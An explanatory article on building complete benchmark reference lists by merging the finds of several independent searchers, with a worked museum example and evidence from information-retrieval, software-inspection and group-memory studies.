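# Building complete reference lists with several independent searchers

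## What a complete list requires and why one searcher falls short

A reference list is the set of items that a team accepts as the full correct answer to a question and uses to score other searches. The questions ask for every item of some kind, such as every trial of a certain vaccine, every company that meets some criteria, or every museum devoted to a single writer. The need for such lists has grown with AI search agents, language models that query the web and read pages by themselves. Several benchmarks now grade agents on whole lists, and those grades are unreliable if the reference list is missing items.

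One way to build the list is to have several annotators (people or software agents) search for the same thing separately, then merge their finds, decide which ones belong, and count how many new items each annotator added. When the last one or two add hardly anything, the team takes that as a sign that little is left, though it is hard to determine how strong that evidence is.

### Membership, precision and recall

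Every list starts from a membership rule, a written statement of what counts. Anything that meets the rule is a qualifying item, whether or not anybody has found it. "Museums devoted to a single writer" is not quite precise enough to be a rule, because it leaves unclear whether to count a birthplace with one furnished room, a house that two novelists shared, or a museum that closed last spring. Annotators who decide these cases differently are searching for different sets.

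A loosely worded question can make its reference list incomplete. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) audited questions from earlier benchmarks, including one about which NBA draftees from 2015–2024, born in the first week of August, had averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". Sasha Vezenkov qualifies through a EuroLeague season, but the supplied answer omits him. The audit changed the wording to "in an NBA season", which made the original list of three names correct.

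That question came from a 900-question benchmark that Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepSearchQA*. They score a response by comparing two sets, the submitted items S and the reference list G:

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose G contains 40 museums and a searcher submits 30, of which 24 are in G. Precision is 24/30 = 0.80, recall is 24/40 = 0.60, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.69. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A searcher who submits only one museum, correctly, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.025. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.51, while F1 is 0.05.

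Recall is the fraction of qualifying items that a list contains, while a list is complete only if it contains all of them. A list with a recall of 0.98 is therefore very good but incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, makes this useful distinction. Both scores assume that G is already known. A team still building G cannot calculate recall, because the denominator is the number of qualifying items in the world, which the team is still trying to find out.

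### Finding is not labelling

In a labelling task, annotators mark each document in a fixed set of, say, 1,000 as relevant or not, so any disagreement is about a document they have both been given. Searchers have no such set, so if one of them overlooks a museum in a small town, there is no wrong mark to find. If they all overlook it, the team's records contain no sign of it.

This upsets the standard agreement score, Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of cases on which two raters agree for the share they would agree on by chance. Let a be the number of items both annotators found, b and c the numbers that only one or only the other found, and d the number that neither found. Then

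κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Searchers, unlike labellers, can't count d, because it includes everything that neither of them wrote down. With a = 16 and b = c = 8, kappa is 0.22 if d is 10, 0.59 if d is 100 and 0.66 if d is 1,000, although the annotators' lists are the same in each case. As d grows, kappa approaches 2a/(2a + b + c), here 0.67, which is the F1 of one annotator's list against the other's. *F-measure* (2025), a statistician's web note, presents this index as "positive specific agreement" for cases where the number of joint negatives is unknown.

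Switching to it fixes the arithmetic but not the main problem. The count d includes both the millions of places that are not writers' museums and the qualifying museums that both annotators missed, so moving sixteen places from one group to the other changes no agreement score. Two annotators who type the same query into the same search engine can produce identical lists of 24 museums, agree perfectly, and both miss the other 16.

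*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that pass items on to a human assessor. If the agents share one way of representing the items, their agreement cannot show that they are right, however many agents there are. Having the assessor check the finds establishes precision but not recall. In the paper's hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of the 200, so precision is 0.60. Recall could be 100% if the other 800 papers are all bad, or as low as 120/920, about 13%, if they are all good. On the open web, nobody knows how many items lie outside the finds, so even this lower bound can't be calculated.

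### Registers and open lists

Some questions are about a set whose members are already fixed. One task in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of table-filling questions, is to find the admission requirements of the universities in the Ivy League and Australia's Group of Eight. Each group has eight members, which anyone can look up. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) is a Korean benchmark built entirely on closed sets of this kind, such as a television season, a sports league or an administrative region. One of its tasks is to find who won in each of 17 provinces in two local elections. The answer must have 34 rows, so counting them shows whether any are missing.

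If a register is trustworthy, any item missing from it can be assumed not to qualify, which database researchers call the closed-world assumption. Without such a register, only the open-world assumption is safe, under which a missing item may or may not qualify. Often each assumption applies to a different part of the same question. If one country kept an official register of all its museums, for example, the closed-world assumption would apply to writers' museums in that country, and the open-world assumption would still apply elsewhere.

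Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accept a set as complete if a document lists all its members or states how many there are, or if they have checked every candidate in a fixed domain. Otherwise, they search list documents, named candidates and category descriptions until they have resolved every plausible candidate, and they call the result a best-effort judgment, not proof. A search that finds no evidence about a candidate counts neither for nor against it. Gupta and colleagues describe the searcher's difficulty of telling apart "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist".

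Even a source that looks like a register can be incomplete. Another question in the *CMASS* audit was how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had her sister Anna as a sibling, and the answer given was two. The source data listed only sisters, but other documents record a brother who lived for two days.

Some lists exist nowhere until somebody assembles them. *Table-as-Search* (2026), a paper on search agents, judged it computationally infeasible to construct an exhaustive answer for its open-ended tasks. The researchers instead merged the verified items found by commercial systems, their own agents and human experts. Domain experts checked the result, and the researchers planned to keep updating it. This seems the right approach to an open list, but the reference answer contains only what those searchers found.

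### What a gap in the list does to a score

Suppose 40 museums qualify and the reference list holds 30 of them. An agent that returns all 40 has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. An agent that returns only the 30 on the list gets a perfect score, despite missing ten museums. Under the categories that Gupta and colleagues use, the first agent's response is "correct with extraneous answers", which they treat as a sign of hedging, or padding an answer with guesses, even though all ten extra museums qualify.

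Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, measured how large the effect can get. Their software searches the web for which health organisations use each of 61 software products, and which other products those connect to. Its output has a precision of 0.34 when scored against a marketplace's own curated list of 998 such relations, but 0.94 when scored against a key that records whether the web page in question states each candidate relation. Of the 803 relations that the software kept and the curated list lacks, 716 (89%) are stated on at least one page. Counting those 716 as correct would raise precision against the curated list to roughly 0.93.

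Some verdicts in the key may be wrong, because a page can contain outdated information and because language models both wrote and re-checked the verdicts. But even if a quarter of the 716 were wrong, precision would still be near 0.78, so most of the apparent error comes from the list.

The page-by-page key is also incomplete, because it covers only the 6,428 candidates that the software proposed. A relation that the software never proposed cannot count as missed, so the recall of 0.71 that Duran and colleagues report on this key measures how well the system labels its candidates. They point out that it does not measure how many relations the system failed to find.

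### Ten people working alone

Wong and colleagues tested how well one careful person can do working alone. Their benchmark has 200 questions, and each answer is a table, averaging about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. In a separate timing study, a task took an average of 2.33 hours and involved an average of 44 web pages. For the test, they drew ten questions in each language and recruited ten additional annotators, who each answered two questions alone. The annotators could use any tool, including AI assistants, had no time limit, and stopped when they were confident that the answer was complete.

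They got 20% of the tables perfectly right. Row F1, which counts a row as correct only if the whole record is, came to 69.2 out of 100. Item F1 came to 82.4; "item" in this metric means a single cell, so a row with one wrong date still earns credit for the rest. (The AI systems on the same benchmark did far worse.)

A perfect table is hard to produce because a single extra, missing or wrong entry rules it out. A person who gets each of 1,000 cells right with a probability of 99.9%, independently, would still produce a perfect table only 37% of the time. Since a perfect table scores 100 on both F1 measures, the overall averages imply that the sixteen imperfect ones averaged about 78 on cells and 61.5 on rows. This suggests that their makers, who had been confident when they handed them in, mostly did much worse than make a few slips.

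Four successes in twenty attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, even if we treat the attempts as independent. The F1 scores also do not separate rows that a person never found from rows that the person found but filled in wrongly, so the test shows that lone searchers fail at whole tables but not how often missing entries caused the failure.

Wong and colleagues report that even the reference answers took several annotators, who had to search, revise and cross-check over repeated rounds, although they describe each question as starting with a single annotator. They also state that people who cross-check each other can come close to 100%, but their results table has a score only for people working alone. A team that works the way the annotators did could be expected to match their answers.

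### The protocol and a running example

A team that wants to use several searchers goes through five steps, in this order:

1. It writes the membership rule, with a cut-off date and the borderline cases it can foresee, before anybody searches.
2. Each annotator searches without seeing the others' queries or finds, and records evidence for every item.
3. The team merges the lists into a union, joins entries that name the same thing in different ways, and notes who found what.
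4. It adjudicates, which means that it settles by an agreed procedure whether each disputed item belongs.
5. It reads the marginal yields: how many qualifying items each annotator added that earlier annotators had not found.

Adjudication comes before counting because otherwise an annotator who padded the list with bookshops and statues would look like the most productive member of the team. Gupta and colleagues similarly checked their benchmark by having three reviewers research the answer without seeing the existing one. Any discrepancy led to a ruling on whether the answer, the reviewer or the question was wrong. Chang and Zhang likewise advise operators to let agents nominate items separately, judge every item in the combined list and log who found each one. The log takes almost no effort to keep and is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

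Take an invented case, much smaller than a real search would be. Four annotators, A to D, look for museums devoted to a single writer and together find 40. Their finds go into an incidence table, with one row per museum and one column per annotator. Five of the 40 rows look like this:

| Museum | A | B | C | D | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novelist's town house in a capital city | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
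| 9. Playwright's birthplace, run by a city | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 3 |
| 22. Essayist's flat, open by appointment | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 2 |
| 31. Poet's cottage, on a village website only | – | – | ✓ | – | 1 |
| 36. Storyteller's schoolhouse, no website | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |

The f-counts summarize the table. f1 is the number of museums that exactly one annotator found, f2 the number that exactly two found, and so on. Here f1 = 12, f2 = 10, f3 = 10 and f4 = 8, a total of 40 museums. The twelve museums in f1 are called singletons, and the team would have missed each of them without the one annotator who found it.

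The table holds 12 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 94 marks, so the four annotators found an average of 23.5 museums each, or 59% of the union. If all 40 museums qualify, the annotators' average recall is at most 59%, and it is lower if all four missed any qualifying museum. The table has no row for museums that all four missed, so its counts begin at f1.

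## Merging by union: what it gains and what it costs

The four annotators in the running example have found 40 museums between them, and the team needs a rule for which to keep. Under union, it keeps every item that at least one annotator found. Under intersection, it keeps only the items that all of them found. A vote falls between the two, with the team setting a threshold k and keeping the items that at least k annotators found. A majority vote requires more than half of the annotators, which here means at least three of the four.

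The f-counts give the length of each list by addition:

| Rule | Finders required | Museums kept | Museums dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1 | 12 + 10 + 10 + 8 = 40 | 0 |
| Two finders | 2 | 10 + 10 + 8 = 28 | 12 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 22 |
| Intersection | 4 | 8 | 32 |

If all 40 museums qualify, a majority vote drops more than half of them. The average annotator found 23.5 museums, so the team of four would end up with a shorter list than its average member produced alone. The dropped museums are the ones that matter most to a test of exhaustive search. Any merging rule would keep the novelist's town house in a capital city, but a majority vote drops the essayist's flat, the poet's cottage and the storyteller's schoolhouse. If an agent later found one of these, it would be counted as an error and lower the agent's precision.

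### A blank cell is not a vote against

Voting has a good reputation because it works well for tasks like labelling. If three people label the same document and each is independently right with probability 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. A larger odd number of such labellers does even better. This works because every labeller has read the document, so each "no" is a judgment about it.

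In a search, a blank cell in the incidence table usually means that the annotator never came across the museum. Three annotators never reached the village website for the poet's cottage, and counting their blanks as votes treats them as if they had rejected the cottage.

The damage depends on the capture probability p, the chance that a given annotator finds a given qualifying item. If m annotators each find the item independently with the same p, then

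P(at least one of m finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

P(at least three of four find it) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The second formula extends in the obvious way to five out of nine. For an easy, a middling and a hard item, the chances of ending up on the list are:

| Capture probability | Union of 4 | 3-of-4 vote | Union of 9 | 5-of-9 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 31.3% | 99.8% | 50.0% |
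| 0.2 | 59.0% | 2.7% | 86.6% | 2.0% |

Going from four annotators to nine raises the hard item's chances under union from 59% to 87%. Under a majority vote its chances go down slightly, so a team that votes can hire more people and get a worse list of obscure museums. (Real annotators tend to miss the same things, which makes the union figures too optimistic.)

A vote does remove errors. If each annotator has a 5% chance of listing a certain bookshop by mistake, again independently, the bookshop gets into the union of four lists 18.5% of the time but passes a 3-of-4 vote only about 0.05% of the time. The team can get most of this benefit without losing the cottage by pooling everything first and then having reviewers judge each item on its evidence. A vote at that stage is a labelling vote, because all the reviewers are looking at the same item.

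### Forty questions, nine searches each

How much a union gains depends on how much people's searches differ. Saracevic and Kantor (1988), in *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. II. Users, Questions, and Effectiveness*, measured this on real questions. Forty people (19 faculty members, 15 graduate students and six people from industry) each wrote down one question from their current work and taped a statement of the problem behind it and what they wanted the answer for.

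Five "outside" searchers then searched each question separately. They came from a paid pool of 36 experienced searchers and worked only from the written question and any thesauri they chose to consult. Three members of the project staff ran four more searches per question. All nine searches for a question used the same bibliographic database on DIALOG, a commercial search service, so differences in the results cannot be due to the source.

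The researchers merged the nine outputs, removed duplicates and sent the union to the person who had asked the question, who judged the relevance of each item. To avoid overloading these users, the researchers generally sent no more than the 150 most recent items per question. The 360 searches retrieved 11,804 distinct items, of which the users judged 5,411. They marked 1,343 as relevant, 1,448 as partially relevant and 2,620 as not relevant.

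The results on overlap are in the companion paper, *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap* (1988). For two searches that retrieved the sets S₁ and S₂, the overlap from the first one's side is

|S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁|

The overlap measure is asymmetric. If one searcher retrieves 10 items, another retrieves 40, and five are in both sets, the overlap is 50% of the first searcher's set and 12.5% of the second's. Comparing each pair of the five outside searchers in each direction gives 20 comparisons per question, or 800 for the whole experiment.

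The mean overlap was 27% for search terms and 17% for items retrieved. Item overlap was still only 18% when counting just the relevant and partially relevant items, so the searchers differed about as much on useful items as on items overall. The distribution was lopsided, with item overlap at 5% or less in 59% of the comparisons and above 95% in about 5% of them.

The overlap in searchers' terms explained only 2.5% of the variation in the overlap in the items they retrieved. Saracevic and Kantor suggest that searchers see different things in a question and express them in different linguistic or logical forms. Comparing annotators' query words is therefore a poor way for a team building a reference list to predict whether their finds will differ.

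The average outside search had a recall of about 0.20, measured against the relevant or partially relevant items in the judged union for that question, so the figure is, if anything, too high. Together, the five outside searches found 1,897 of these 2,791 items, or 68%. This is a large gain from adding people who had the same question, the same database and similar experience.

The data offer little evidence that one searcher working harder would have done as well as several. The average search took 27 minutes and used about ten terms, and across all 360 searches neither the time spent nor the number of commands or terms had a significant effect on recall. However, search times were not assigned at random, and people may well have spent longer on harder questions, which would hide a benefit of persistence.

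The four staff searches differed in what the searcher had to start from:

| Starting material | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| Taped statement of the problem only | 0.32 |
| Written question, expanded with terms from a thesaurus | 0.25 |
| Taped statement and written question | 0.23 |
| Words of the written question only | 0.18 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant. Searches limited to the words of the question did worst, and knowing why the person was asking seems to have helped. Oddly, recall fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when searchers had the written question as well as the tape, and the paper offers no tested explanation. The same three people did all the searches, four per question, and Saracevic and Kantor acknowledge that the searchers may have learned from one search to the next. Even the best method missed about two thirds of the pool.

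### What the singletons cost

Nearly half the items in this experiment's union were irrelevant, and the irrelevant items were concentrated among those that only one search had retrieved. The odds in the table below are the number of relevant or partially relevant items divided by the number of irrelevant ones.

| Searches that found the item | Relevant or partially relevant | Not relevant | Odds |
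|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,715 | 2,020 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 515 | 355 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 173 | 128 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 128 | 68 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 136 | 24 | 5.67 |
| 6 | 61 | 14 | 4.36 |
| 7 to 9 | 63 | 11 | 5.7 |

Odds of 0.85 correspond to a 46% chance of being relevant, and odds of 5.67 to an 85% chance. The odds rise unevenly, with items found three times slightly less likely to be relevant than items found twice, but they jump clearly at five. Saracevic and Kantor regard this pattern as one of their most important findings.

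Keeping only the items that several searchers found would raise precision but lose most of the relevant material. A majority vote, five out of nine, would keep 309 items, of which 260 are at least partially relevant. Precision would rise from 52% to 84%, but 91% of the relevant material would be lost. Requiring only two finders would raise precision to 64% and still lose 1,715 of the 2,791 relevant items. Across all 40 questions, the nine searchers had only five items in common.

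Singletons, the items found by only one searcher, made up 61% of the relevant items and 77% of the irrelevant ones. They are both the main gain from pooling and the main source of error. A threshold on the number of finders can't separate the relevant singletons from the irrelevant ones, because they all have a count of one, so somebody has to look at them.

Saracevic and Kantor advise having several people search separately and examining the intersection first. This is sensible for someone who wants a few good papers quickly. A team building a reference list can also start with the intersection, but it must then examine the papers outside it.

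The error rate probably doesn't carry over to museums. A DIALOG search returned whatever matched the query, and "partially relevant" is a matter of degree. An annotator who opens a page, checks it against a written rule and records the evidence should produce a much lower share of false singletons than 54%. But singletons still seem likely to be wrong more often than entries found by several annotators, because different people can usually find a real museum in several ways, while a misread web page is often one person's mistake. However, a mistake on a page that everybody reads will look well supported.

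### Teams that hunt for faults

In Saracevic and Kantor's experiment, recall was relative to what the nine searches had found. Software engineers have run a similar experiment in which the true list was known. Before writing a program, developers write a document stating what it should do, and inspectors check the document for faults such as contradictions or missing functions. Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed in *N-Fold inspection* (1990) that N separate teams should inspect the same document and pool their reports. Schneider, Tsai and Martin tested this in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992) by planting a known number of faults in a document and giving it to nine teams.

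The document described a railway control system. On average, one team found 35.1% of the planted faults, while all nine together found 77.8%, according to Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*. They ran further experiments with students on two much shorter documents, again in teams of three:

| Document and inspectors | One team | All teams pooled |
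|---|---|---|
| Costume shop, final-year students (average of three experiments) | 38.9% | 83.3% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 36% | 76.4% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 20.1% | 58.8% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 22.9% | 62.1% (8 teams) |

Pooling at least doubled the yield in every case, and seven first-year teams together found more than a single final-year team did. More time made little difference. Final-year teams with 40 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as other teams with 20.

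One of the costume shop experiments shows how much the stricter rules can miss. Seven teams searched for 18 planted faults. No fault was found by all seven, so the intersection was empty. Most faults were found by fewer than half of the teams, so a majority vote would have kept fewer than nine. The union contained 15, and no team found the other three.

The gain from pooling is also smaller than simple probability suggests. If nine teams each had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault, together they should find 98% of the faults (1 − 0.65⁹). The actual figure was 78%. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) attributes the gap to the teams' shared training and inspection method. Some faults may also be hard for anyone to spot, which would reduce the union too.

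Kantorowitz and colleagues analysed only the planted faults and ignored whatever else the teams reported, so these experiments did not measure how many false positives merging adds. Daun and Brings examined this with 22 inspection groups of four or five reviewers each. They found that simply pooling all the reports added enough false positives to make the validation of the requirements worse in some cases, and that more tailored ways of combining the reports did considerably better. A development team that has to investigate every alleged fault may reasonably prefer a shorter list. The extra checking is easier to justify for a reference list, because the team does it once and every later test depends on the result.

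There is also some evidence against splitting people into separate teams. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues randomly assigned team sizes and numbers of teams to 88 inspections of a compiler that professional developers were writing. Two teams of two found no more defects than one team of four, and not measurably more than one team of two, although the two teams found few of the same defects.

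This last result is puzzling at first, because two lists with hardly any overlap must make a union longer than either. The explanation must lie in the comparison, which was between different pieces of code. Perhaps the code that went to two teams happened to contain fewer defects, or the pieces varied enough to hide a real gain. The true number of defects was unknown, so we can't tell which from this experiment. It does suggest that four people in two teams are not automatically better than four people in one. Two people working separately did outperform one, though, and did about as well as two working as a team.

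Porter and colleagues also sorted the issues recorded at the inspection meetings. Only 18% were true defects, 22% were false positives, and 60% concerned style or readability. Some reviewers always reported style issues, while others never did. For these issues, a blank cell can mean that the reviewer saw the line and thought it was fine. Similarly, a museum annotator might visit the page for a birthplace with one furnished room and decide that it doesn't count. A reader of the incidence table can't tell this from never having seen the page, unless annotators also write down the candidates they rejected.

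### One museum under two names

Before a team can merge lists by union, it has to know which entries refer to the same thing. This was easy for Saracevic and Kantor because all the searches for a question used the same database. In an N-fold inspection, a single moderator removes duplicates from the teams' reports. Matching entries is harder when annotators search the open web, because they copy names from different pages and in different languages.

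Take museum 22 in the running example, the essayist's flat, which annotators B and C both found. Suppose B recorded it under the essayist's name and C under the name of the foundation that runs it. If nobody notices, one museum with two finders becomes two museums with one finder each:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Items in union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries matched | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Essayist's flat counted twice | 14 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 41 |

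Both rows have 94 marks, so checking the total will not reveal the mistake. The duplicate adds one item to the union but two to the singletons, which a team examines to judge how much it may still be missing. A few such duplicates can make a nearly finished search look far from finished. The duplicate also distorts later scoring, because an agent that returns all 40 museums, each once, gets a recall of only 40/41 against a list with 41 entries.

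The opposite mistake is to merge two different museums. Suppose A found the house where a poet was born, D found the house in another town where the same poet died, and both wrote down "Poet's House". If the team merges these two singletons, f1 falls from 12 to 10, f2 rises from 10 to 11, and the union shrinks to 39. The list loses a qualifying museum, and the search looks more complete than it is. This seems worse than leaving a duplicate in, because a reviewer reading the list may well spot a duplicate but would see no sign that a museum is missing.

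Names are therefore only a starting point for matching entries. The four raw lists contain 94 entries, which make 4,371 possible pairs, too many to compare carefully. A team can group the entries by writer and by town, remove differences in spelling, accents and language, and then compare entries within each group. An identical street address or official website is better evidence of a match than a similar name. The team must also allow for museums that have moved or been renamed, since two annotators may have used pages from different years.

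Even good evidence can lead to a wrong merge when matches form a chain. Entry 1 may share an address with entry 2, and entry 2 may share a website with entry 3. If the website belongs to a foundation with two museums, entries 1 and 3 may be different museums, but software that merges all entries linked by matches will join all three. Checking each resulting group as a whole is safer.

### One item or three?

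Some entries overlap without referring to the same thing. Suppose A records a novelist's estate as one museum, and B records the house, the writing hut and the archive on that estate as three. If the estate should count as one museum found by both searchers, but the team treats all four entries as distinct, f1 rises from 12 to 16, f2 falls from 10 to 9, and the union grows to 43. Comparing names or addresses can't resolve this. The membership rule has to define the unit, for example as an institution with its own opening hours or its own ticket.

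If the rule counts them as three museums, the team must also decide whether A found all three. A's evidence may be a page that describes the whole estate, or one that mentions only the house. The team should mark A as a finder of the writing hut only if A's own record shows it. Otherwise the table would credit A with a find that B made.

The costume shop document from the inspection experiments contains an example of this. According to one line, the system will store only a customer's name and address and will delete them after two years. Three of the 18 planted faults involve that line. It conflicts with a promised list of customers active over the past three years, with a list ordered by the ages of customers' children, and with a list of troublesome customers. A team that reported "this line keeps too little information about customers" had arguably found one, two or all three of the faults.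 Each fault adds 5.6 percentage points to the detection rate, so the moderator's decision about how many to count could matter as much as an extra team.

### What to record for each find

Porter and colleagues used paper forms that work well for matching finds. While reading alone, each reviewer wrote down the page and line number of every suspected defect. At the meeting, the team gave each confirmed defect an ID, and reviewers who had already found it copied that ID onto their own forms, which linked their separate finds without changing them.

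For museums the same arrangement might look like this:

| | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|
| Name as written | Essayist's Flat | Foundation Reading Room |
| Address | 14 Mill Street, second floor | 14 Mill St. |
| Evidence | City tourism page: visits by appointment | Foundation's page: rooms as the essayist left them |
| How found | Query for writers' homes in the city | Link from a list of literary foundations |
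| Date | 3 March | 5 March |
| Item number after merging | 22 | 22 |

The team should add the item number without overwriting anything else. If the foundation's reading room turns out to be a separate place on the first floor, someone can then split item 22 and restore the two original finds. This would be impossible if the merged list kept only one name per museum. Keeping both names also helps when the list is used as a reference, because an agent may submit either one and the scorer has to recognize it.

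The "how found" row shows whether two annotators reached a museum by separate routes or copied it from the same page. If they used the same page and it is wrong, the second mark adds no support. The evidence row matters most for singletons, because no second annotator recorded them.

Rejected candidates also need an entry, with the reason for the rejection. Otherwise, new annotators will keep reporting the birthplace with a single furnished room as a new find, and someone will have to investigate it again each time.

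## Independence: separate work and separate errors

The formula for the union of several lists assumes that annotators find each museum independently. Independence can mean that annotators work separately or that their errors are unrelated, and a team can enforce only the separate work.

Procedural independence means that annotators cannot see or influence each other's searches or finds before the team merges the lists. It depends on how the team organises the work. Statistical independence is a matter of probabilities. By the standard definition, which Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, use, two events X and Y are independent if

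P(X | Y) = P(X) and P(Y | X) = P(Y)

In words, knowing that one of them happened does not change the chance of the other.

Suppose annotators A and B work in different cities and never communicate, but use the same search engine, which puts the poet's cottage on its ninth page of results. Learning that A missed the cottage should make us think B is more likely to have missed it too, because A's miss suggests that the cottage is hard to find. The misses are therefore not statistically independent, even though the searches are procedurally independent.

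### Rules that keep the searches apart

Five rules cover most of the ways in which one annotator's work can leak into another's:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No shared notes | One annotator passing on a find, a useful website or a good query |
| Interim lists stay hidden | Copying a colleague's finds, skipping them, or stopping on reaching a colleague's total |
| Lists are locked before merging | Adding finds or dropping doubtful ones after seeing the other lists |
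| Queries and visited pages are logged | Copying that nobody could detect afterwards |
| No common starting list | Everyone following the same links from the same dozen museums |

The team has to lock the marks in the incidence table as well as the items. When B sees the storyteller's schoolhouse in the merged list, B may honestly remember coming across it and ask for a mark. The team should add the mark only if B's log shows the page and B's locked list has the entry.

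The ban on a common starting list applies to the team's coordinator. An annotator who finds a list of writers' museums while searching can use it and log it. Similarly, when Knight and Leveson had students write the same program separately, they told the students not to discuss the project but let them consult any source, reasoning that two companies might well use the same textbook too.

They also answered questions about the task only by email, so that nobody would accidentally reveal something in conversation. If a question exposed a general flaw in the instructions, they sent the answer to everyone. This would also work for questions about the membership rule, as long as the answers don't reveal what an annotator has found. If an annotator asks whether the storyteller's schoolhouse counts, for example, the coordinator should send everyone a ruling on former schools in general.

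These rules are inconvenient, and the case for them rests on two premises. The first is that annotators who see other people's finds anchor on them and look in fewer new places. The second is that overlap between two lists is informative only if neither annotator copied from the other.

### Does seeing other people's finds narrow the search?

Psychologists have often compared people who produce ideas together with people who work alone and then pool their ideas, counting each distinct idea once. The pooled list is a union in the sense used here. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

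To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe had 60 psychology students suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. The students worked for 15 minutes in sets of four, with three sets in each of five conditions. Some sat around a table, while others sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking. In two of the conditions with lights, students could speak only when nobody else was.

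| Condition | Distinct ideas per set of four |
|---|---|
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106.0 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but ignored | 102.7 |
| Around a table | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, unable to hear the others | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, able to hear the others | 37.7 |

Having to wait for a turn cut output by about half. Hearing the others' ideas made no significant difference. However, the average was lower for those who could hear them, and three sets per condition is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

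This is good evidence against searching in a meeting, but it is little evidence on whether annotators should hide their lists from each other. Annotators who share a spreadsheet can see each other's finds without waiting for a turn, and none of the five conditions tested that combination. Electronic brainstorming does allow it, since participants type at the same time and can read what the others have typed. According to *Electronic Brainstorming*, the evidence that it beats working alone and pooling the results is weak. So seeing other people's ideas doesn't seem to help much, but this doesn't show that it does harm.

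Memory experiments give more support to the anchoring premise. In *Collective Memory*, Weldon and Bellinger (1997) showed 40 pictures and words to students in groups of three, then asked them twice to recall as many as they could. Individuals recalled 28% on average, groups working together 48%, and three individuals' pooled lists 57%. The gap between groups and pooled individuals was larger when students retold a short story, at 60% and 73%.

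The pooled lists probably contained more errors than the groups' lists. On the first attempt, groups wrote down an average of 1.6 items that had not been on the list, and individuals 1.3. Pooling keeps every wrong item, so three individuals' lists combined could contain as many as 3.8 on average.

Weldon and Bellinger were not certain why groups did worse. They suggest the cause may be related to a known effect in which people who see part of a list recall fewer of the remaining items than people who see none of it. This is close to the anchoring premise. Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, combined 75 results from 64 studies and found that groups reliably recalled less than pooled individuals, especially when the groups were large. They think the pattern fits the theory that other people's contributions disrupt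 how each person searches their memory. Barber, Harris and Rajaram, in *Why two heads apart are better than two heads together*, point to growing evidence that this disruption is not the only cause.

Searching the web is different from searching one's memory. An annotator who loses their place can check the browser history, and a colleague's find may suggest a new query. None of these experiments tested people looking for unfamiliar items in outside sources, so the anchoring premise is plausible for annotators but unproven. If it were the only argument for hiding the lists, a team could reasonably leave them visible.

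### What copying does to the counts

The premise about overlap does not depend on psychology. Suppose that A and B search separately and find 24 museums each, 16 of which are the same. Now suppose instead that B has access to A's list, does the same amount of searching, and either copies everything on it or leaves out everything that A already has:

| What B does | Length of B's list | f1 | f2 | Union |
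|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only B's own finds | 24 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Adds all of A's finds | 32 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Omits whatever A already has | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The union contains the same 32 museums in every row and is missing the same others. But singletons make up half of the union in the first row, a quarter in the second and all of it in the third. A team that takes many singletons as a sign of many missing items would think the copied search was nearly finished and the divided one had hardly begun. This can happen even when annotators are honest, because skipping a colleague's finds is an efficient way to work.

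In Weldon and Bellinger's experiment, some students first tried to recall 40 items alone and others tried in a group, and then everyone tried again alone. On the second attempt, those who had been in a group recalled 16 items each, compared with 12 for the others. But when the researchers pooled the second attempts in threes, the former group members had about 23 distinct items and the others about 24. The group session had made each person look more thorough without lengthening the combined list, because the former group members recalled more of the same items. On average, 2.1 people recalled each item on the combined list after a group session, compared with 1.5 without one.

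Errors can spread in the same way. Members of a group may pass on things that the others never studied. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds* calls this memory contagion. If one annotator mistakes a bookshop for a museum and three colleagues copy the entry, the incidence table shows the bookshop with four finders. Reviewers who give less attention to items with many finders would then probably miss the error.

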